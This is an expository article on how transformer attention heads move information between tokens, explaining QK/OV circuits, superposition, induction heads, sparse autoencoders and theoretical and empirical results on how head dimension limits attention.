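# Attention head dimension and how transformers move information between tokens

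## How an attention head moves information between tokens

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. Much of the computation happens at each position separately, but attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. If a prediction depends on a name from the previous paragraph, some head has to bring that name forward. A model may have from about a hundred to several thousand heads.

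Each head moves information between tokens through a narrow channel. The vector that represents a token inside the model has hundreds to tens of thousands of entries, while the vectors inside a single head often have 64 or 128. This smaller number, the head dimension, limits how much one head can move in one step. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what algorithms a trained network runs, want to know how much of the channel heads use, and whether a typical attention behaviour moves one small fact or a large block of information.

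### The residual stream

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector of length d_model from a lookup table, the embedding. Each layer in a stack then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic paper that supplied most of the vocabulary for later work on attention heads. They treat the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and writes to it.

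A layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes information within a position, and the attention part moves information between positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this distinction. After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual stream at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these logits become the probabilities of the next token.

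### One head, step by step

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, shrink a vector from d_model entries to d_head entries. The fourth, W_O, expands a vector from d_head entries back to d_model. Here x_i is the residual stream vector at the current position i, and x_j is the vector at any position j up to and including i. The head does the following.

1. It computes a query at the present position and a key at every position j: q_i = W_Q x_i and k_j = W_K x_j.
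2. It scores each position by the dot product of query and key, scaled down: s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head.
3. It applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results are attention weights A_ij, all positive, that sum to one. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.
4. It computes a value at every position, v_j = W_V x_j, and adds the values up in proportion to the weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
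5. It multiplies r_i by W_O and adds the outcome to the residual stream at position i.

This procedure comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head, so wide heads produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, which slows learning, so they added the scaling in step 2. The head excludes positions after i, because a model that has to predict the next token must not have access to it.

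Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads of dimension 64 in a model with d_model = 512. They preferred several narrow heads to one wide one because a single head has only one set of attention weights, so it averages over everything it attends to. Eight narrow heads can attend to eight different places with about the same amount of computation. The original formula stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own W_O and adding up the outputs, so each head's computation is independent of the other heads in its layer.

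### The QK and OV circuits

The four matrices never act alone. Queries and keys matter only through their dot product, and a value reaches the residual stream only by way of W_O. Substituting the definitions gives

q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

output at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The product W_QK, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and the product W_OV, called the OV circuit, determines what the head moves from there. To show that the two are separable, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record all the attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of the vectors it attends to, so all of a head's nonlinearity comes from determining where to attend.

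The QK and OV circuits are both square matrices with d_model rows and columns, but each has rank at most d_head. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can read or write, and a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than the smallest dimension of its factors, which here is d_head. In the OV circuit, row r of W_V computes one number from the attended token, that number scales column r of W_O, and the head's contribution is the sum of d_head such terms. The QK circuit is likewise a sum of d_head products, each multiplying one number from the query side by one from the key side.

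GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has d_model = 768 and 12 layers of 12 heads, each with d_head = 64 (*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, 2026). A general 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 free entries, whereas the OV circuit of one head is the product of two matrices with 98,304 entries in total. Because W_V maps 768 dimensions to 64, it sends at least 704 independent directions to zero. If two tokens differ only along those directions, the head moves the same content from either of them. Another head may well discard different directions. The same head's keys may also depend on directions that its values discard, so a property can influence whether the head attends to a token without being part of what it moves.

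Many models also add constant bias terms, which change none of the above. Nearly all normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* how to fold most of that operation into the neighbouring weights. This leaves one scaling factor per token, which depends on the token's whole vector, including directions the head otherwise cannot read.

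Elhage and colleagues give typical ratios of d_head to d_model between about 1/10 and 1/100. They call the value vector a bottleneck because a head can move information from one position to another only through it. A model can move more information by giving a second head the same attention pattern, and they note that models sometimes do this.

### Features and superposition

A 64-dimensional head is not necessarily limited to 64 properties of a token. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents. They acknowledge that the term is hard to define well, but their preferred working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, meaning one unit of an MLP. They work from the hypothesis that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations.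 If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths a_1 and a_2, the activation vector is a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2, where w_1 and w_2 are their directions.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Superposition uses these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. This causes interference, in which one active feature makes its neighbours appear slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few occur at the same time.

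Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed the trade-off in a very small network that compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recovered them. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model but makes all features equally important. It distinguishes partial representation, where features overlap and the network still drops some, from full representation, where every feature has a direction. The original team found it very unclear how much of this carries over to real language models, and the toy networks contain no attention.

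The number of features that pass through a head's OV circuit can exceed the circuit's rank. A 64-dimensional value vector can represent far more than 64 features if few occur together, though it still contains only 64 independent numbers about any one token.

### Skip-trigrams and induction heads

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied transformers with attention layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model of this type, a head's basic operation is to link an earlier token A, the current token B, and a token C that becomes more or less likely to come next. They call the pattern "A … B C" a skip-trigram. For example, in the text "keep the deadline in", the current token is "in", and the head attends back to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind".

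In this example, the QK circuit handles the pair "keep" and "in", and the OV circuit handles the pair "keep" and "mind", but neither handles all three tokens together. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind to be very common in the weights of their models. A skip-trigram involves about as little content as an attention behaviour can, because the head only needs to read one direction (the attended token is "keep") and write one (a push towards "mind" and "bay").

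A list of skip-trigrams only approximates the behavior of even a one-layer model. Attention weights sum to one, so when another token in the text draws strong attention, it leaves less for the rest and can suppress a skip-trigram's effect.

Induction is the other standard behaviour, and it needs two heads in different layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which an induction head helps to continue with "sat on the mat". It works like this:

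- In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and writes what it finds there into the residual stream. The position of the first "sat" now holds a record that "cat" came before.
- In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the present token, the second "cat". Its keys come from the records that the previous-token head left. Query and key match at "sat", so that is where the head attends.
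- The OV circuit copies the attended token, and "sat" becomes more likely.

A head in the first layer could not do this, because the vector at "sat" does not yet contain any information about "cat". When a later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output, Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. Q-composition is the same for queries. In V-composition, a later head moves information that an earlier head has already moved, and the pair acts like one additional, "virtual" head. Their first analysis of a two-layer model found significant composition only between the induction heads and a single previous-token head. They later traced part of that result to a software bug. The corrected analysis still shows the previous-token head's role, but it also shows some further composition, mainly with a head that attends to the last several tokens.

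Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behaviour, which makes them easy to count. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, about 3% of heads have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, and the highest scores reach 0.98. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) provides some direct evidence for the role of the previous-token head. It describes an experiment that took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained copy. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, which is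 a small effect, but those heads still had their random initial weights.

Induction demands much more of the channel than a skip-trigram does, because it has to work for any token. The QK circuit must match any token with itself, and the OV circuit must preserve the identity of any token. In GPT-2 small, a head has 64 dimensions in which to distinguish a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Even induction heads differ in what information they move. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit contains previous-token heads and induction heads, connected in the expected way, but the induction heads' output indicates that "John" occurred earlier and where, instead of copying the next word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025)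 describes another type of induction head that copies whole words or expressions made of several tokens, alongside the heads that copy token by token.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find candidates. An SAE rebuilds an activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In the standard form, given in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), an encoder computes a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), where σ sets most entries of a to zero, and a decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of a measures how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂. To keep most entries of a at zero,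 some versions add a penalty on active features and others keep only the k largest entries.

Researchers usually judge the result by two numbers. L0 is the average number of features active per token, and reconstruction error is the difference between x and x̂, often given as mean squared error (MSE). Allowing more active features lowers the error, so neither number alone is enough to compare methods. Researchers usually train each method at several levels of sparsity and plot error against L0. A method with a lower curve needs fewer active features to reach the same error.

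Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrate a weakness in this reading using artificial data with 50 known features, 11 of them active on average. An SAE restricted to five active features had an error of 2.73 after training, while an SAE built from the true features under the same restriction had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE achieved its lower error by blending features that tend to occur together, so the plot would have led a researcher to reject the SAE with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. Comparisons of L0 at equal error are therefore decent evidence that one description is more compact than another, but weaker evidence that either contains the features the model uses.

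A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but instead of reproducing its own input, it learns to imitate an MLP's computation by predicting the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured L0 and how much the model's predictions got worse when the transcoder replaced the real MLP. Transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on both measures. In a blind test, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, a difference too small to separate the two methods.

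Later evidence on transcoders is mixed. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP output is by design a sum of a few known vectors, so the learned directions can be checked against the true ones. The transcoder's directions had an average similarity to the true ones 52.6% higher than the SAE's. On ordinary models, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a large share of the active transcoder features in late layers, often more than half, closely match single neurons of the original MLP. The remaining features varied more between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a stand-in for the MLP by keeping only its most active neurons and adding a small trained correction. This stand-in had a higher reconstruction error than transcoders but preserved the model's predictions better, so low error is also an imperfect guide to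 faithfulness.

In this basic form, neither tool reveals much about attention. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a model's MLPs with transcoders and followed the connections between features, of which roughly a hundred were active per token. They froze the attention weights to keep those connections linear, so their method accounts for the information that passes through OV circuits but not for why the heads attended where they did.

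### How much a head moves at once

The rank of a head's OV circuit sets only an upper limit on how many dimensions of information the head can move. A head with 64 dimensions may use a few of them for one behaviour and others for another, and a single behaviour may involve several heads. The attention feature is a more informative unit than the head. It consists of a condition on two tokens and the content that moves between them when the condition holds.

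The skip-trigram and the induction head suggest that attention features could come in two sizes. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues write in *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary 2025 report from Anthropic's interpretability team, that a feature might tend to use either a single dimension, as in a skip-trigram, or many, in order to copy large chunks of information. Some known behaviours fit neither description well. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues mention heads in slightly larger models that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is more than one direction but much less than the full identity of a token. Such heads could be exceptions between two common sizes, or attention features could come in every size. How much information does an attention feature move at once, and do the amounts fall into distinct groups?

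## What a head's dimension limits

An attention feature that a single head implements can use at most d_head dimensions, because the QK and OV circuits each have rank at most d_head. It is less obvious what a model loses by having heads of 64 or 128 dimensions, and the loss differs between the two circuits.

For the OV circuit, the limit comes from the size of the head's result r_i, which contains d_head numbers, while attention weights over N tokens contain N − 1 numbers that can vary freely. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) proves that once a head attends over more than d_head + 1 tokens, different sets of attention weights can produce the same output, so later layers cannot recover the weights from that output. Avoiding this over a million tokens would require vectors about a million entries long.

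The limit on the QK circuit is harder to interpret because the circuit only needs to score the right tokens above the others, and a small number of dimensions can separate a very large number of tokens.

### The low-rank bottleneck

The best-known theorem on head dimension is from *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020). It concerns one head and one sequence of n tokens, with no mask, so every token can attend to every other. The queries, keys and token vectors all have dimension d. An attention pattern here is a table of positive weights, one for each pair of tokens, that sum to one for each query.

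- If d is at least n and the token vectors are linearly independent, then for every attention pattern there are matrices W_Q and W_K that produce it exactly.
- If d is smaller than n, there are token vectors and patterns for which no W_Q and W_K will do.

The first part holds because a matrix can send independent token vectors to n separate coordinates, so W_Q and W_K can produce any n by n table of dot products. If each dot product is √d times the logarithm of the desired weight, dividing by √d and exponentiating gives back the weight. For the second part, Bhojanapalli and colleagues give a counterexample with d = 1 and two tokens, whose vectors are the numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever W_Q is, so both of its scores are 0 and it has to attend to the two tokens equally, which rules out a 75/25 split, for example.

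That counterexample relies on token vectors with a single entry, but a rank argument also covers real models, where d_model is much larger than d_head. The logarithm of an attention weight is its score minus a constant for that query, so the logarithms form a table of rank at most d_head + 1. For an arbitrary pattern over n tokens, the table usually has rank n, so a head can produce every pattern only if d_head is at least n − 1. With a language model's mask, d_head must still be at least n/2 − 1, because the second half of a text can attend to all of the first half, which leaves an unmasked block of n/2 rows and n/2 columns.

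The paper's experiments used BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018. The large version has d_model = 1024, and most of its pretraining used sequences of 128 tokens. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared 336-million-parameter versions with 8, 16 and 32 heads, giving head dimensions of 128, 64 and 32. As predicted, scores fell slightly as the head dimension shrank. The F1 score on SQuAD, a question-answering test, went from 90.89 to 90.61 to 90.45, and accuracy on the inference test MNLI went from 85 to 84.5 to 84.4.

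They then fixed the head dimension at 128, halved d_model to 512 and varied the number of heads. Going from 8 heads to 32 raised F1 from 89.6 to 90.95 but also raised the parameter count from 168 million to 319 million. The largest of these models matched the best standard one with slightly fewer parameters and half the embedding size. Simply using fewer, wider heads did not help in their tests. They recommended setting the head dimension equal to the length of the input.

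Model builders did not follow this advice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, has a context window of 1,048,576 tokens but a head dimension of 512. A useful head therefore does not need to be able to produce every pattern. The theorem also allows different weights for each sequence, while a trained head has to use the same weights on every text. And as Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025) note in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, the theorem implies nothing about what several low-rank heads can do together.

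### Picking one token out of many

With d_head = 1, a score is the product of two numbers, the query and the key. If three tokens have the keys 1, 2 and 5, a positive query gives the top score to the token with key 5, a negative query gives it to the token with key 1, and a query of zero produces a tie, so no query makes the token with key 2 score higher than the others. However many tokens there are, only the one with the largest key or the one with the smallest can score higher than all the others. In higher dimensions, some query makes a token score higher than all the others exactly when its key is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the keys.

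Two dimensions are enough for a head to give any one of any number of tokens the highest score. If 100 keys are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each token's query equals its own key, then every key is a corner of the polygon they form and each token scores 1 with itself. Its neighbours on the circle are 3.6 degrees away and score cos 3.6°, or about 0.998, so the margin is about 0.002. To put 90% of the attention weight on the right token, the model would have to multiply all the scores by about 1,460. Even then, an error of more than 1.8 degrees in the query's direction would give another token the highest score. The margin shrinks with the square of the number of tokens, so with 1,000 keys it would be about a hundred times smaller.

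With many dimensions, the right key scores well above the wrong ones. The dot product of two random unit vectors in 128 dimensions is typically about 0.09 in size. If a query matches one key exactly and there are 100,000 random wrong keys, the right key scores 1 and the best wrong key typically scores about 0.37. The standard estimate for N wrong keys in d dimensions, √(2 ln N / d), gives 0.42 because it is an upper limit on the average best wrong score. Multiplying the scores by about 15 is then enough to put 90% of the weight on the right token. Queries and keys with entries of about 1.1 in size provide that scaling, even after the division by √d_head.

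The number of dimensions a head needs therefore depends on its task. To reproduce arbitrary attention patterns, it needs about as many dimensions as there are tokens. To give any chosen token the top score, it needs two, if the arithmetic is precise enough. To do that with a margin that tolerates noise, it needs a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, proved a version of the logarithmic result for sparse attention, in which each token attends to at most k others and at most k others attend to it. They showed that a head can approximate every such pattern with the same W_Q and W_K if only the input changes. For a given k and accuracy, the dimension needed grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, and a causal mask does not change this.

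The constants in the theorem are large. For 1,000 tokens that each attend to one other, with the unwanted weights below a tenth of the wanted one, the formula gives about 4,750 dimensions, more than the number of tokens. The proof also constructs the input to suit the pattern, which isn't possible with real text. So the theorem supports the rate of growth but does not show that 128 dimensions suffice for any particular length.

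### How many relations a layer can store

A head's QK circuit also has to store many pairs of tokens in which one should attend to the other. In the skip-trigram "keep … in mind", for example, "in" should attend to "keep". Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, worked out how many such pairs the QK circuits of one layer can hold.

Adler's setting has m items and m′ relations, each pairing an item with another that it should attend to. The layer receives a subset of the items and has to find, for each one, which of its partners are also in the subset. The limited resource is the total key dimension D_K, which is the number of heads times the dimension of each head.

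A lower bound on D_K follows from counting. The QK weights of a layer contain 2 · d_model · D_K numbers, and if each number carries a fixed number of bits, the layer can realise only so many different lists. There are "m(m − 1) choose m′" lists to tell apart. So D_K has to be at least proportional to

(m′ / d_model) · log(m² / m′).

Adler also proved the bound for real-valued weights, provided that the weights and embeddings have limited size and a fixed margin separates the scores of related and unrelated pairs.

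The result also includes a construction that nearly reaches the bound when each item has exactly one target and is the target of exactly one other item. Each item gets a random signature, a list of d_head entries that are each +1 or −1. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is its target's signature. The right pair scores d_head, while wrong pairs score around √d_head in magnitude, so a dimension proportional to log m is enough to separate the right pairs from all the wrong ones. If each item has its own perpendicular direction in the embedding, one head is enough.

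When there are more items than embedding dimensions, the items are in superposition and interfere with one another. In Adler's construction, this interference grows with the number of targets that a head serves. A single head that serves all m targets needs a dimension proportional to (m / d_model)² · log m. If m / d_model heads each serve d_model targets, every head needs only about log m dimensions, and the total is proportional to (m / d_model) · log m. Several small heads thus need fewer total dimensions than one large head, even though no item attends to more than one target. Adler notes that the comparison applies within this construction and does not rule out a better design for a single head.

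These figures come from a simplified model that compares the highest score across heads with a threshold. With the usual softmax, each head's dimension also has to grow with the square of the logarithm of the context length, because the scaled score of a correct match grows only as √d_head and has to outweigh every distractor in the context. The total for the many-headed construction then becomes proportional to (m / d_model) · (log m)².

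Adler then trained small layers of the simplified kind on 64 to 512 items, with embeddings of 16 to 64 dimensions. Accuracy rose sharply within a narrow range of D_K. The smallest budget that reached an F1 score of 0.99 was close to 1.19 · m log m / d_model, a formula that explains 94% of the variation. At that threshold, heads had between 5 and 24 dimensions, with a median of 11.

A more realistic test used a full transformer layer with softmax, an MLP and the frozen embeddings of 6,144 tokens from GPT-2 small. The layer had to look up a token's memorised partner and then find what the context paired that partner with. Layers with several heads came close to perfect accuracy at a total key dimension of 512. With a single head of 256 or 512 dimensions, some training runs collapsed to zero accuracy and the rest stopped at about 81%. Heads could also be too narrow, as splitting a total key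 dimension of 64 into eight heads of 8 dimensions was counterproductive.

Adler's lower bound applies to arbitrary lists, which a layer has to store pair by pair. A relation that follows a simple rule can require much less capacity. For example, an induction head has to match every token with itself, which it can do by projecting all the embeddings into the same small space. Among 50,257 random unit vectors in 64 dimensions, the highest dot product between a given vector and any other is typically about 0.5, compared with 1 for the vector with itself. So the QK circuit of one head in GPT-2 small could in principle distinguish every token in the vocabulary, although it could not store an arbitrary partner for each one.

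### One wide head against many narrow ones

Many narrow heads cannot always replace a wide one. Amsel and colleagues studied nearest-neighbour search, in which a layer receives N target points and one source point, all on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and must output the target closest to the source. One head with d_head = d can do this for any N. Its QK circuit is a large multiple of the identity matrix, so the closest target gets almost all the attention. Its OV circuit is the identity, which copies that target in full.

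If heads have a smaller rank r, a single layer needs roughly (d/r)^(1/ε) of them to reach a relative squared error of ε. If the error has to be very small, the number grows exponentially with d. This holds even with only two targets. It also holds if each head has a full-rank OV circuit and can use any rule to turn its r-dimensional view of the targets into attention weights, so the difficulty is in the matching.

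The task is hard because two random targets in a high-dimensional space are both almost perpendicular to the source, and which one is slightly closer depends on small contributions from every direction. A head that reads only some of the directions has only weak evidence of which target is closer. In the earlier example with 100,000 wrong keys, the right key stood out so clearly that a projection into fewer dimensions would have preserved the answer.

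Adler's results favour narrow heads and those of Amsel and colleagues favour wide ones, but the tasks differ. Memorised pairs of discrete tokens can be divided among separate heads, whereas a comparison of overall similarity can't be divided like this because it uses all directions at once.

Extra layers help somewhat. For two targets, Amsel and colleagues constructed a two-layer network in which every head has rank 1. Each head is right only slightly more often than chance, and the second layer takes a majority vote. The number of heads grows as d³/ε², which is large but no longer exponential. They conjecture that no fixed-size network of low-rank heads can handle every N.

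In their experiments, which used 64-dimensional points and standard transformers with MLPs, the best low-rank model had five layers and a head dimension of 32. It did no better than a one-layer model with a single 64-dimensional head and far fewer attention parameters. (This leaves out some five-layer models that failed to train well.)

Experiments on in-context linear regression gave similar results. In this task, the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear function, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. Amsel and colleagues found that using fewer than the usual eight heads improved accuracy at the same parameter count. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that six-layer transformers with eight heads could not solve the task unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input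 dimension.

Both tasks use synthetic vectors that spread across all dimensions of the space. Amsel and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs depend on data distributed the same way in every direction, and that how to extend them to text is an open question. If the properties that matter for a typical match in a language model occupy only a few dozen directions, a 128-dimensional head loses little.

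The trade-off also affects the content that heads move. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers*, analysed a layer that has to output a weighted sum of earlier tokens under a fixed total dimension. Their bound on the error has two terms. One shrinks as heads get wider, because a head narrower than the token vectors cannot copy them whole. The other shrinks as the number of heads grows, because several heads together can single out a position more precisely. For the sum of the previous four tokens, each with 8 dimensions, and a total of 256, the best allocation gives each of the four positions eight heads of 8 dimensions. Training a one-layer model on this task led to the same optimum. In this task, a head needs exactly as many dimensions as the content it copies, and adding more heads is better than making each one wider.

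### Head sizes in current models

In the original transformer, the number of heads times d_head equals d_model, and for years nearly every model followed this rule. In *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) knew of no model in which the product differed from d_model by more than a factor of two. They found no theoretical reason for the rule, which was originally meant to match the parameter count of a single full-size head. Most models in their survey had head dimensions between 64 and 128, although d_model had grown sixteenfold since the original transformer, to 8,192 in the largest LLaMA. In most open-weight families, such as Llama 3, larger models still have more heads rather than wider ones.

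The rule has since become much less binding, mainly because of memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and this cache becomes very large in long contexts. Grouped-query attention saves space by having several heads share one set of keys and values. The heads in a group share W_K and W_V, but each has its own W_Q and W_O. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists 96 of 138 catalogued models as using this method or a close relative of it. The size of the cache then depends on the number of groups rather than the number of heads, so designers can choose d_head without reference to d_model divided by the number of heads.

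Latent attention goes further by compressing each token in a layer into one short vector and storing only that. Every head computes its own keys and values from this vector. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 128 heads, d_model = 7,168 and a compressed vector with 512 entries, according to the comparison in *DeepSeek V4*.

The successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has much wider heads. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 128 query heads of 512 dimensions each, again with d_model = 7,168. That is about nine times the 56 dimensions each head would have under the old rule. All 128 heads share a single key-value head, and one 512-dimensional entry serves as both key and value, as Lockwood notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Each compressed entry also pools neighbouring tokens, 4 in some layers and 128 in others. A separate branch of the layer attends to the most recent 128 tokens.

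With such sharing, the rank limit also applies to heads jointly. In a standard layer, each head can read its own d_head directions of the attended token, but in grouped-query attention, the heads in a group share W_V and so read the same directions. They can still attend to different tokens and write to different directions. In DeepSeek-V3, the values for all 128 heads come from a shared vector of 512 numbers per token, so the heads together can move at most 512 independent numbers from any one token. Widening the heads in such a design does not raise this limit unless the shared vector also grows.

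### What happens when researchers change the head size

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. It compares models with 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. At each model size, the models differed only in the quarter of their layers that attended to the full context. These layers had either many heads of 128 dimensions, half as many of 256, or a quarter as many of 512, with the parameter count and KV cache size held constant. The models were trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on 8 billion in sequences of 262,144.

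The main test was RULER, 13 tasks that mostly involve finding information in a long text, run at lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. The last column of the table gives the average score on eight ordinary tests with short inputs. All scores are out of 100.

| Head dimension | RULER, 0.6B | RULER, 3B | RULER, 3B after fine-tuning | Short tests, 3B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 49.7 |
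| 256 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 51.8 | 48.6 |
| 512 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 58.5 | 50.5 |

Wider heads did better at retrieval at both model sizes, while the short tests showed no clear trend and the training loss barely changed. The size of the retrieval effect is uncertain because the 0.6B figures are averages over three runs with standard deviations of roughly 4 to 8 points, and each 3B model had only one run.

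Tokui and colleagues also varied the two circuits separately in the smaller model. With queries and keys of 512 dimensions and values of 128, the score was 37.8. With the sizes reversed, it was 31.3, the same as when queries, keys and values all had 128 dimensions. Extra width therefore helped the model more with finding the right place than with carrying content away from it. One possible reason is that 64 of the query and key dimensions in every full-attention head also encode position through rotary embeddings, which leaves 64 free dimensions in the narrow heads and 448 in the widest.

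At every head width, the 0.6B models averaged between six and eight heads that specialise in retrieval, so the gain did not come from having more of them. These heads made up 7% of all heads in the models with 128-dimensional heads and about a quarter in those with 512-dimensional heads. The wide-head models therefore had a larger share of their attention parameters in retrieval heads.

Narrower heads did better in at least one ablation. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) tested head dimensions of 8, 16, 32 and 64 in a non-standard form of attention based on exact matches, with models of up to 309 million parameters. Heads of 64 dimensions gave a somewhat higher loss than the best narrower setting, although the gap shrank as models grew. At 309 million parameters, they were also less accurate at finding a single item in a long text. The paper's larger models still used 64 dimensions because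 having fewer heads made them faster.

Yu and colleagues proved that widening a fixed number of heads brings diminishing returns, especially on long sequences. This need not conflict with the retrieval results, because the theorem concerns how varied a head's attention weights can become, while RULER measures what a model learns to do with them. The trained models are better evidence of the practical value of wide heads in long contexts.

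Tokui and colleagues also repeated the long-context stage of training with all the attention matrices frozen. During this stage, the average RULER score did not change with 128-dimensional heads but rose by 4.0 points with 256 dimensions and by 7.4 with 512. Unfreezing the matrices added about 2 points at every width. Most of the advantage that wide heads gained in this stage therefore came from changes in other parts of the network, such as the embeddings and MLPs, which apparently learned to produce vectors that the heads could match more easily.

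## What it means for an attention feature to have a dimension

A head's dimension is a design choice that anyone can look up, but the dimension of an attention feature is harder to establish because researchers first have to decide what counts as a single feature.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) used the term "attentional feature" for a relationship between two tokens, which a model implements through some linear combination of its heads. Jermyn and colleagues call its two parts the QK-condition (where information moves from and to) and the OV-condition (what information moves). If x_i is the residual stream vector at the present token and x_j the one at an earlier token, the two parts are

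score = Σ_n (a_n · x_i)(b_n · x_j), for n from 1 to N

content = Σ_m (u_m · x_j) w_m, for m from 1 to M.

Each term in the score is one query-key match between the direction a_n at the present token and the direction b_n at the earlier one. Each term in the content reads the direction u_m at the earlier token and writes w_m at the present one. The QK dimension is the smallest N that produces the right scores, and the OV dimension is the smallest M that produces the right content.

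A feature in the residual stream, such as "this token is 'keep'", is a property at one position. An attention feature connects two positions, typically by reading one such property and writing another. To avoid confusing the two kinds of feature, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "attention unit" in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*.

We can infer little about either dimension from the rank of an attention pattern. Suppose every token in a text of 1,000 tokens attends only to the token before it, and the first token attends to itself. The pattern has rank 999, but the head may be moving a single direction of content. As *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) points out, research on "low-rank" attention covers patterns, weights and head outputs, so the phrase can refer to different findings.

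### Directions in the weights, in the activations and on one input

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces that read from mutually perpendicular directions and write to mutually perpendicular directions. The strengths of these pieces are the matrix's singular values, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. A matrix with singular values 5, 5 and 0.001 has rank 3, although its third piece contributes almost nothing. Its effective rank, which depends on how even the singular values are, is about 2.

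Researchers can also compute the effective rank of activations, such as a head's outputs over many texts, but the result depends on the texts chosen. A head that can move information along 64 directions will have an effective rank near 1 if its outputs vary along only one of them in the sample.

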